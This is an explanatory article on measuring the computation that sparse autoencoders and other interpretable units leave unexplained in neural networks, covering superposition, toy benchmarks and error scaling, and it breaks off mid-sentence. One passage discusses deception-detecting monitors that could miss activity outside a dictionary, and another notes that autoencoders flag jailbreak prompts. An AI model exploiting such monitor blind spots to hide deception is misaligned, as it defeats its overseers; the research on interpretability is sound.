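# Measuring the computation that interpretable units leave unexplained in neural networks

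## What interpretable units are and what can escape them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, step by step. A network is a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, and the list at one layer for one input is an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Researchers want to describe such a point in words, for example that the text is in Arabic or that the request is dangerous, so they need units that each stand for one concept. Every set of units tried so far leaves some of the network's activity undescribed. Many researchers call this remainder dark matter, and their methods of measuring it can give conflicting results.

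### Neurons, features and superposition

The most obvious unit is the neuron. Many layers apply a fixed function to each entry of the activation vector separately, and each such entry is a neuron. One simple function of this kind is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Some neurons are easy to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Others are much harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

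A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored a sample of a language model's neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which items were neurons. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the author could not even guess what it responded to.

Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues say that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, but in practice they treat a feature as a direction in activation space. When several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A direction may correspond to a single neuron or to a combination of hundreds of neurons.

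A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these overlapping directions to store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues showed this trade-off in a model that had to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the model kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions, because rare features are seldom active at the same time and a ReLU at the output can filter out a little interference.

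The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two things that people often treat as the same. Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, if two perpendicular features in a two-dimensional space each lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis, which no rotation can do when there are more features than dimensions.

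The case against neurons may also be weaker than it looked in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each text position separately) give as sparse a description as the learned dictionaries that researchers built to replace them.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

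The usual replacement is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, together with its activation, is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a layer of 512 neurons and mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

An encoder first decides which latents are active and how strongly:

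$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $b_d$ a fixed offset. The matrix $W_e$ has one row per latent, and $b_e$ sets how strong the evidence must be before a latent switches on. The result $f$ has 4,096 entries, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents and puts the offset back:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

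Each column of $W_d$ is one latent's direction, with length one. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss with two parts, averaged over a dataset $X$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first part penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, and it keeps most latents inactive. Without the second part, the problem would have no unique solution, because countless combinations of the 4,096 directions add up to the same 512 numbers.

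Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses two of them. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every latent below a learned threshold. In all of these designs, the reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$, the part of $x$ that the dictionary failed to rebuild.

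The SAE learns only to match activations, and the formulas include neither concepts nor the model's output. Researchers label the latents afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts on which each one is active.

### Constraints on the model and constraints on the description

A monosemanticity constraint is any pressure that makes each unit stand for one concept. Researchers can apply it during training, for example by choosing an activation function that favours readable neurons, as in the SoLU models, or by allowing only a few neurons to be active or only a few connections to exist. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* limits the connections and reports circuits simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. But this method requires training new models from scratch, and they take so much compute to train and run that, according to the post, the method is unlikely ever to produce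 frontier models directly.

Bricken and colleagues tried training models with sparse activations but abandoned the approach. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation using cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. Suppose the data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx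 0.69$. The ambiguous neuron therefore gives the lower loss. An SAE avoids this problem because it minimises squared error, which does not reward ambiguity in the same way.

An SAE is the other kind of constraint, one that researchers impose on a description of a finished model. If a model trained under a constraint still computes something outside its readable units, that is a fact about the model (though perhaps not about any ordinary model). But what an SAE leaves out depends on both the model and the SAE. When Bricken and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the output of their 4,096-latent SAE, the model lost 21% as much predictive ability as it lost when they zeroed the layer. With a 131,072-latent SAE on the same model, the figure was 5.5%.

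Some error comes from the loss function alone. If a latent's direction exactly matches an activation of length $a$, the SAE's loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the latent's value and $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates the activation's length by $\lambda/2$ even though it has learned the right direction. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes this underestimate, known as shrinkage, as a common fault of SAEs with this type of penalty.

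### How the term "dark matter" changed its meaning

Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic was an early user of the phrase "dark matter" in interpretability, in a short note in *Circuits Updates* (2024). His team had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features in a Claude model, some of which represented San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and small coffee shops. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such things, which suggested that there were at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found, each correspondingly rarer in the data. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and suspected that many of the remaining features might never be extracted. A footnote explains that he meant "dark matter" in the older astronomical sense, as matter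 that nobody can observe directly but whose influence is visible.

Olah used "dark matter" to mean a population of rare features. Later the same year, Engels and colleagues used it for something they could compute, the unexplained variance in activations, and found that part of this variance is predictable from the activations themselves. *Resurrecting the Salmon* uses the term more narrowly, for features with a simple linear structure that the SAE has not yet learned. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), it means the mechanisms that a diagram of the model's computation leaves unobserved. These meanings overlap at best, since a rare feature may add almost nothing to the variance and a large error vector may contain no features.

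The worry behind all of these uses is that a dictionary could miss activity that matters for what people hope to do with interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the goal in an essay as a kind of MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". One hoped-for application, which came up when Lex Fridman introduced Olah in the Lex Fridman Podcast's episode with Amodei, is to detect from a model's activations that it is trying to deceive the person it is talking to. If the activity that would reveal the deception falls outside the dictionary, a monitor that reads only labelled units would show a list of harmless concepts that looks complete.

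Computation can escape interpretable units without the model concealing anything on purpose. The SAE misses Olah's rare features because it is trained on too few examples of them. He thought these features were less important because they are rare, which is fair if the aim is to account for average behaviour. It is less reassuring for an auditor, since the behaviour an auditor most wants to catch may also be rare. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether it captures the model's computations.

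### Unexplained variance, unexplained effect and unreliable labels

The simplest measure of a remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. It divides the average squared length of the reconstruction error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Another approach is to replace the model's real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts, which captures the unexplained effect on the output. The 21% and 5.5% above were measured this way, and they depend on the comparison with a zeroed layer. Bricken and colleagues warn that zeroing may be an especially damaging baseline, which would make any dictionary look good by comparison.

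An error that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large effect on a later layer. Suppose the activation is (10, 1) and the dictionary has a single latent, which points along the first axis. The best reconstruction is (10, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1). The error's squared length is 1 out of a total of 101, or about 1%, so the dictionary is excellent by this measure. Now suppose a later layer takes a weighted sum of the two numbers. With weights (0, 5), it should receive 5 but receives 0 from the reconstruction, so it loses its whole input. With weights (1, 0), it receives 10 in both cases and loses nothing. Conversely, a dictionary with only the second axis would miss 99% of the squared length, but the layer with weights (0, 5) would still receive 5. The effect on the later layer depends on the part of the error that lies along its weights, which the error's length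 does not determine.

Activations in real language models can be more lopsided than (10, 1). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activations are so large that most of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside that direction. As in the toy case, if the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the overall FVU understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1 - w_1)$. This factor is 101 for activations in the proportions of (10, 1) and was roughly 890 for Qwen.

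That still compares variance with variance, but Delisle and Tan also have some evidence that the neglected directions mattered to the output. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the resulting SAEs degraded the models by up to 44% less at the same sparsity.

A dictionary could do well on both counts and still leave some computation unexplained, because some of its units have an effect but no reliable label. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. When it was highly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same problem with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the best-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the time when it is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and the author fears that naming latents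 after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". Ameisen and colleagues agree that human descriptions are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a unit is active.

High automated scores for labels are not enough to show that latents explain a model's computation. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, trained an SAE on the result, and found that its latents had a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on one particular token, which made them easy to label but not very informative about computation.

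A large effect doesn't guarantee that a unit is meaningful either. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary by how much damage removing them caused, and on average 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second dictionary that differed only in its random starting point. A label for such a latent would describe something specific to one training run. Several of these latents jointly rebuild the dominant direction while their other components cancel out. Removing one disrupts this cancellation, which seems to cause much of the measured damage.

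Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the original model performs, and even a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee it. The problem arises most directly for transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input and can therefore replace the layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the layer, and so be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They check for this by perturbing units in the original model and comparing the effects with those their diagrams predict. The predictions are reasonably accurate a few layers downstream and much less accurate further on.

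## Tests on small networks whose true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers can't count how many a dictionary has missed. If an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, the error could come from a thousand rare features, from one common feature whose strength the SAE gets wrong, or from meaningless activity. Researchers therefore also test dictionaries on artificial activations, which they make by adding together directions they have chosen, and check which of those directions the dictionary finds. Alternatively, they train a small network on such data and look at what each neuron does. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses known features to test SAE benchmarks, because researchers can check whether a high score indicates a good SAE only when they know the true features.

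### The toy model and its two measures

Most of this work builds on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, of which the five features squeezed into two numbers were a small case. The input $x$ has $n$ entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the input into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

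$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. To read the feature back, the model multiplies $h$ by the same column, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features.

The simplest kind of superposition stores two features in one dimension as an antipodal pair, meaning that they point in exactly opposite directions, with $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = -1$. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 0.8, then $h = 0.8$. The readout gives 0.8 for feature 1 and $-0.8$ for feature 2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so both values are right. If both features are active at the same strength, they cancel and the model loses both. This loss hardly matters when the features are rare. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear readout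 would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Elhage and colleagues measure superposition in the whole model by the number of dimensions per feature:

$$D^* = \frac{m}{\|W\|_F^2}$$

The denominator of $D^*$ is the sum of all squared entries of $W$. The columns of $W$ have length about 1 for stored features and about 0 for dropped ones, so this sum roughly counts the stored features. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, $D^*$ fell as the features became rarer, but it stayed at 1 and at 1/2 over wide ranges of rarity. At 1/2, the features were in antipodal pairs.

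For a single feature, they define a dimensionality $D_i$. If $u_i$ is the column $W_i$ scaled to length one, then

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{(u_i^\top W_1)^2 + (u_i^\top W_2)^2 + \dots + (u_i^\top W_n)^2}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the model stores the feature. The denominator sums the squared projections of all features, including feature $i$ itself, onto feature $i$'s direction. For a feature of length 1 that is orthogonal to all others, the denominator is $1 + 0$, so $D_i = 1$ and the feature has a dimension to itself. In an antipodal pair, the denominator is $1 + (-1)^2 = 2$, so $D_i = 0.5$ for each feature. Three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane have $D_i = 2/3$ each, which adds up to the two dimensions they share.

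Both measures require the true feature directions, so they cannot be applied directly to a language model. Effective features, a measure used on language models, is computed from SAE latents instead.

### A feature with almost no weight can score 1

Because $D_i$ is a ratio, it can be high even when the model barely stores the feature. For example, if $W_1 = (1, 0)$ and $W_2 = (0, 10^{-6})$, the second feature is practically absent, but its numerator and denominator are both $10^{-12}$, so $D_2 = 1$, the same as for a feature with its own dimension.

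Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit published in July, pointed out this blind spot but used a different example, a tiny feature $(10^{-6}, 10^{-6})$ beside $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The audit gives the tiny feature a score of 1, but its formula leaves out the scaling to length one. Without that scaling, the numerator should be $\|W_i\|^4$, as in the equivalent formula that Shi and colleagues use, but the audit has $\|W_i\|^2$. By the original definition, the tiny feature scores almost 0 because the two large features overlap with its direction. The blind spot is therefore real but narrower than the audit suggests, since it affects weak features only where the model stores almost nothing else along their direction.

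A low score can also wrongly suggest that a feature was dropped. When Bal compressed 160 very rare features into 20 dimensions, every feature scored about 0.08 (or about 0.11 by the original definition), and the audit treats anything below 0.1 as possibly dropped. But the columns had an average squared length of 1.40, and the model recovered its inputs well. Low scores are expected here because 20 dimensions shared evenly among 160 features leave only an eighth of a dimension each. Bal's remedy for both problems is to check $\|W_i\|^2$ alongside $D_i$.

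### Matched latents that never fire

The audit's main experiment tests whether a latent that points in the right direction also has any effect. Bal trained a toy model with 32 features of declining importance and 8 dimensions. The model stored 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations. A feature counted as recovered if its direction and some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones.) By this standard, a TopK SAE with four active latents recovered all 22 features in each of three training runs.

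For the causal test, Bal gave the toy model inputs with only one feature active, set the matched latent to zero, and compared the drop in that feature's output with the average change in the others. In the good SAE, the median ratio was above 100. But for two of the 22 features nothing changed, because the matched latent had not fired on any of the 500 inputs containing the feature, even though the cosine similarities of these two matches were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

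Antipodal pairs explain both cases. Features 1 and 8, for example, pointed in opposite directions, and the same latent was the best match for both. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so this one fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Bal could still raise feature 8 in the output by forcing the latent to a negative value. A researcher could steer the model with this latent but could not detect feature 8 by monitoring it.

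This is partly a fault of the matching rule. A comparison that kept the sign would give $-0.9997$ and reject the match. The audit also tests only the best match for each feature, so another of the 128 latents may have represented feature 8.

The audit's abstract says that up to 77% of features passing the recovery bar had no causal effect in a deliberately poor SAE with 13 active latents. But that figure is 17 out of all 22 matches, and the text identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the bar. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic training procedure, 18 features passed, and 3 of them had latents that never fired. Earlier runs with the same settings had recovered only 11% of features on average. The experiment shows that features can pass the bar without having a causal effect, but the rates vary too much between runs to establish how common this is.

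### Making neurons monosemantic in 2022

Researchers can also use planted features to test constraints on the network itself. In an early attempt, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, 2022) compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers and trained a network with one layer of neurons, usually 1,024, to recover the features. They activated one feature at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total activation came from a single feature.

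Networks with the same loss had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, where the bias is the number a neuron adds to its input before the ReLU. A negative bias keeps a neuron from firing until its input is strong, which filters out interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near $-1$. No neuron fires at that point and the network cannot learn, so for the first half of training they also applied a slight pull towards zero, which raised the biases until neurons began to fire. At every learning rate they tried, this method produced highly monosemantic networks.

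Loss rose only slightly, if at all, compared with networks that started from ordinary biases. It was indistinguishable with 16 to 128 neurons, slightly higher with 256 to 512, and lower with more than 512, when there were more neurons than features. The larger drawback was the number of neurons needed, because giving every feature its own neuron takes at least as many neurons as features, and each one adds computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation in wide layers by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that fully connected networks did better for the same amount of computation.

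Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 neurons that responded to most features. The number of these neurons rose with the size of the compressed input, from 33 when the input had 32 numbers to 130 when it had 128. Because the features were known, Jermyn and colleagues could work out what these neurons did. Together they passed on a faint linear copy of the input, which added roughly 9% to 16% of a feature's strength to its output. This corrects for the monosemantic neurons, which output zero for weak signals because most of those are interference. Sometimes the feature is present, so the best estimate is slightly above zero.

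This remainder was small and useful, and spread across nearly all the features, so no single-concept label would have fitted any of the 65 neurons. In the same paper, Jermyn and colleagues could not explain how their most polysemantic networks worked, even though they knew every feature, having planted them all.

The method had limits even on toy tasks. A negative starting bias was not enough by itself when the network had to compute absolute values. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when the average input had about 128 active features compressed into 64 numbers. The networks also minimised squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy loss, which an ambiguous neuron can lower, as Bricken and colleagues showed with a four-token example.

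### Why sparse codes lose signals spread over many dimensions

A faint signal spread over many directions is also hard for a sparse dictionary to represent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proved this for an idealised case. They model the activation on a passage of reasoning as the sum of two parts:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

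The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that recurs in such passages, for example the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one passage to the next. It follows a normal distribution spread evenly over $k - 1$ directions perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other. The second part has an expected energy (squared length) of $b^2$, or $b^2/(k-1)$ per direction.

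The dictionary in this model is perfect. It has exactly one latent for each of the $k$ directions and would rebuild $h$ without error if it could use them all. A sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$ costs a strong cue only the usual shrinkage of $\lambda/2$, but it zeroes every coordinate smaller than that. The other coordinates have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so when $k$ is large nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The energy that the code recovers from them is on average at most

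$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

which falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

A Top-K code with $K$ active latents causes no shrinkage, and it almost always keeps a cue that is much larger than the other coordinates. If $R_K$ is the energy it recovers from the spread-out part, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_K]}{b^2} \le \frac{K}{k-1}\,\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

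The recovered share is at most the share of directions that $K$ latents can cover, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of directions. The factor is needed because the code picks the largest coordinates, which hold more energy than average. With 50 active latents and 4,095 directions, the bound is about 24%, and a direct calculation for normally distributed coordinates gives about 10%. So even a dictionary that contains every correct direction would lose about 90% of this part of the signal.

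The bound is much weaker in narrow layers. With 767 directions and 50 latents it exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing, and $k$ can never exceed the width of the activation vector. The bound also depends on its assumptions. Real SAEs have more latents than dimensions and could assign some of them to combinations that occur often, whereas $g$ has no recurring combinations to learn. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, in which they took latents that were more active on reasoning text than on other text and inserted a few associated words into passages without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. That fits the idea that SAEs pick up cues, but it does not show that sparsity is the reason.

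### Dictionaries that settle in wrong solutions

Even when every feature is sparse and has a single direction, a dictionary can reconstruct the activations with zero error and contain no true feature. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such solutions exist when there are more latents than features.

For example, suppose two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, are never active together, and three latents point along $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, each scaled to length one. Feature 1 activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to $(1, 0)$. Feature 2 activates the first and third in the same way, and they add up to $(0, 1)$. The error is zero, although every latent is at least 45 degrees away from both features. An L1 penalty would favour the true directions here,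 because the penalty is lower for one latent at strength 1 than for two at 0.71. A TopK SAE that allows two active latents would not favour them.

Training can also get stuck in a suboptimal solution. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one latent responds to both features and outputs $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ each time, while a second latent never fires. The squared error is ½ per feature, whereas the correct dictionary would have none. But small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone do not reduce the error, and the second latent receives no training signal. They proved that a suboptimal solution of this kind exists for every grouping of features among latents that an encoder can produce, provided at least one latent gets several features. This may explain why resetting dead latents during training lowered the final loss of their SAE for Llama 3.1 8B.

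Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with planted features to see how often trained SAEs find the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, as did Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) in *SynthSAEBench*. The three benchmarks differ most in how crowded the features are.

| Benchmark | Planted features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Latents |
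|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | 1.3 | 16,000 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 3,200 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 4,096 |

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch rather than per input, found 3 of the 3,200. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance (an FVU of about 0.29), but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7% to 9%.

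Almost all the features that the SAEs found were among the most common. The frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose imply that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature. Olah had rare features like these in mind when he spoke of dark matter.

Sometimes a smaller error even goes with worse features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their data more realistic by letting features occur together and arranging many of them in hierarchies, like breeds of dog. Matching pursuit, an SAE design that picks latents one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, had the best reconstruction but was poor at recovering features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, its explained variance rose but it recovered them less well, which suggests that it was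 using interference between features to fit the data.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, the best design reached an F1 score of 0.88 for detecting when its matched features were active. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that are detected.) Classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so the information was present in the activations. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features one by one. They chose a dictionary this small because they expect dictionaries for language models to be too small as well.

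The same SAE design can perform very differently on different benchmarks. BatchTopK recovered 85% of features in the uncrowded data of Tang and colleagues but only 3 of 3,200 in the crowded data, even though the uncrowded test used a stricter standard for recovery. A recovery rate therefore depends on the planted data as much as on the SAE.

### From planted features to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to work in a language model. This is a fair argument if the planted features are no harder to find than real ones. Nobody can check that because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap. Their benchmark starts from random directions and pushes them apart slightly, whereas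 a trained network may arrange its features so that interference does less harm, as the toy model does with antipodal pairs. But real features may instead be harder to find, for example if some of them are not single directions.

Bal tried to repeat the audit on GPT-2, whose true features are unknown, so Bal had to estimate each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not. Bal also lowered the threshold for a match from 0.90 to 0.5. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a match, and for one of them the matched latent never fired. The other 76 may be missing from the dictionary, but the prompts may also have given poor estimates, or GPT-2 may have no single direction for these concepts.

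When a network's true features are unknown, researchers usually score SAEs on how well people or models can label the latents, how well the latents detect known concepts, and how precisely the latents can edit the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on language models with SAEs whose latent directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Good scores therefore cannot establish that a dictionary has found a model's features, and researchers cannot use the error that remains in even the largest dictionaries to calculate how many features those dictionaries are missing.

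## How much sparse dictionaries leave out of language models

Researchers can measure how large an SAE's reconstruction error is and how much it harms a language model's predictions, but they cannot infer from the error how many features the model has. Neither measurement gives a single figure for a model, because the size of the error depends on the dictionary, the layer and the text, and how large the harm looks depends on the baseline.

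### What to divide the error by

FVU is 0 for a perfect dictionary and 1 for one that always outputs the average activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report the same ratio as "normalized" mean squared error, but they first scale every activation vector to length one. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, divide each token's squared error by the squared length of that token's activation, then average over tokens, leaving out the highest and lowest 5%.

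The choice between pooling errors across tokens and averaging each token's relative error matters because some activations are far longer than others. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. Suppose the average activation is zero and two tokens have squared lengths of 10,000 and 100 and squared errors of 10 and 40. The FVU is 50/10,100, or only 0.5%, because the first token accounts for almost all of the total squared length. Relative to each token's own squared length, the errors are 0.1% and 40%, which average about 20%.

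The two ratios also differ in whether they subtract the average activation. Suppose the average is (10, 0) and a token's activation is (10, 1). A dictionary that outputs only the average misses everything that distinguishes this token, and its squared error is 1. FVU divides that error by the activation's squared distance from the average, which is also 1, so 100% is unexplained. The other ratio divides it by the activation's squared length, which is 101, so only about 1% is unexplained. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

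### Sparsity, layer and position

The error falls as L0 rises, because more active latents can fit more of each vector. But raising L0 after training reduces the error only up to a point. When Gao and colleagues let a trained TopK SAE use more latents than it used in training, the error fell a little further and then rose substantially.

A dictionary can also achieve low error without being informative. Reconstruction becomes trivial when the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could also reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but nobody would learn anything from it. Comparisons between dictionaries are most meaningful when L0 is small and the same for both.

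The error also varies by layer. Zaher and colleagues measured it in 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers all 68 layers of the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The error rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle, dipped, and rose sharply again at the end. Raising L0 lowered the whole curve without changing its shape. In GPT-2 small, however, Gao and colleagues found that the error grew with depth until the last two layers, where it fell.

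Tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because their activations carry more features, so Engels and colleagues measured only tokens after position 200. They also compared dictionaries of different widths on the same tokens in Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. The larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as the smaller ones.

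### Unfamiliar text

These figures are all averages over ordinary text, but an auditor may care more about unusual text. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on simple children's stories that should contain no typos, and trained SAEs on its activations for the same stories. They then put typos into new stories. When every word had a typo, a story activated nearly 30% more distinct latents in layer 6 than without typos. Unfamiliar inputs also often had a larger reconstruction error.

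They combine the two signs into a score for an activation $x$:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that latent is active. A latent active on half the examples adds nothing, since $\ln 1 = 0$, while one active on one example in a thousand adds about 6.9 times its activation. Suresh and colleagues report that SAEs also flag successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) as unfamiliar in this sense.

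In their interpretation, unfamiliar text makes the language model itself use spurious concepts. Results from Llama 3.1 8B give this some support. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos, while the number of active latents rose. But the toy SAEs' training data contained no typos, so these SAEs may have used many latents to represent what a better dictionary would represent with one. The count of active latents also covers a whole story rather than a single token, so it can rise without any increase in L0. Under either explanation, a dictionary's average FVU probably understates how much it leaves unexplained on the inputs least like its training data.

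Suresh and colleagues used SAEs with an L1 penalty, in which the number of active latents (L0) can vary from token to token. A TopK SAE uses the same number on every token, so its L0 could not rise on unfamiliar text.

### A power law that levels off

The obvious remedy for a large error is a larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested this in 2024 by training TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the normalised error followed a formula that simplifies to

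$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term is a power law that shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on $n$ and is therefore a floor. Putting numbers into the formula gives these errors:

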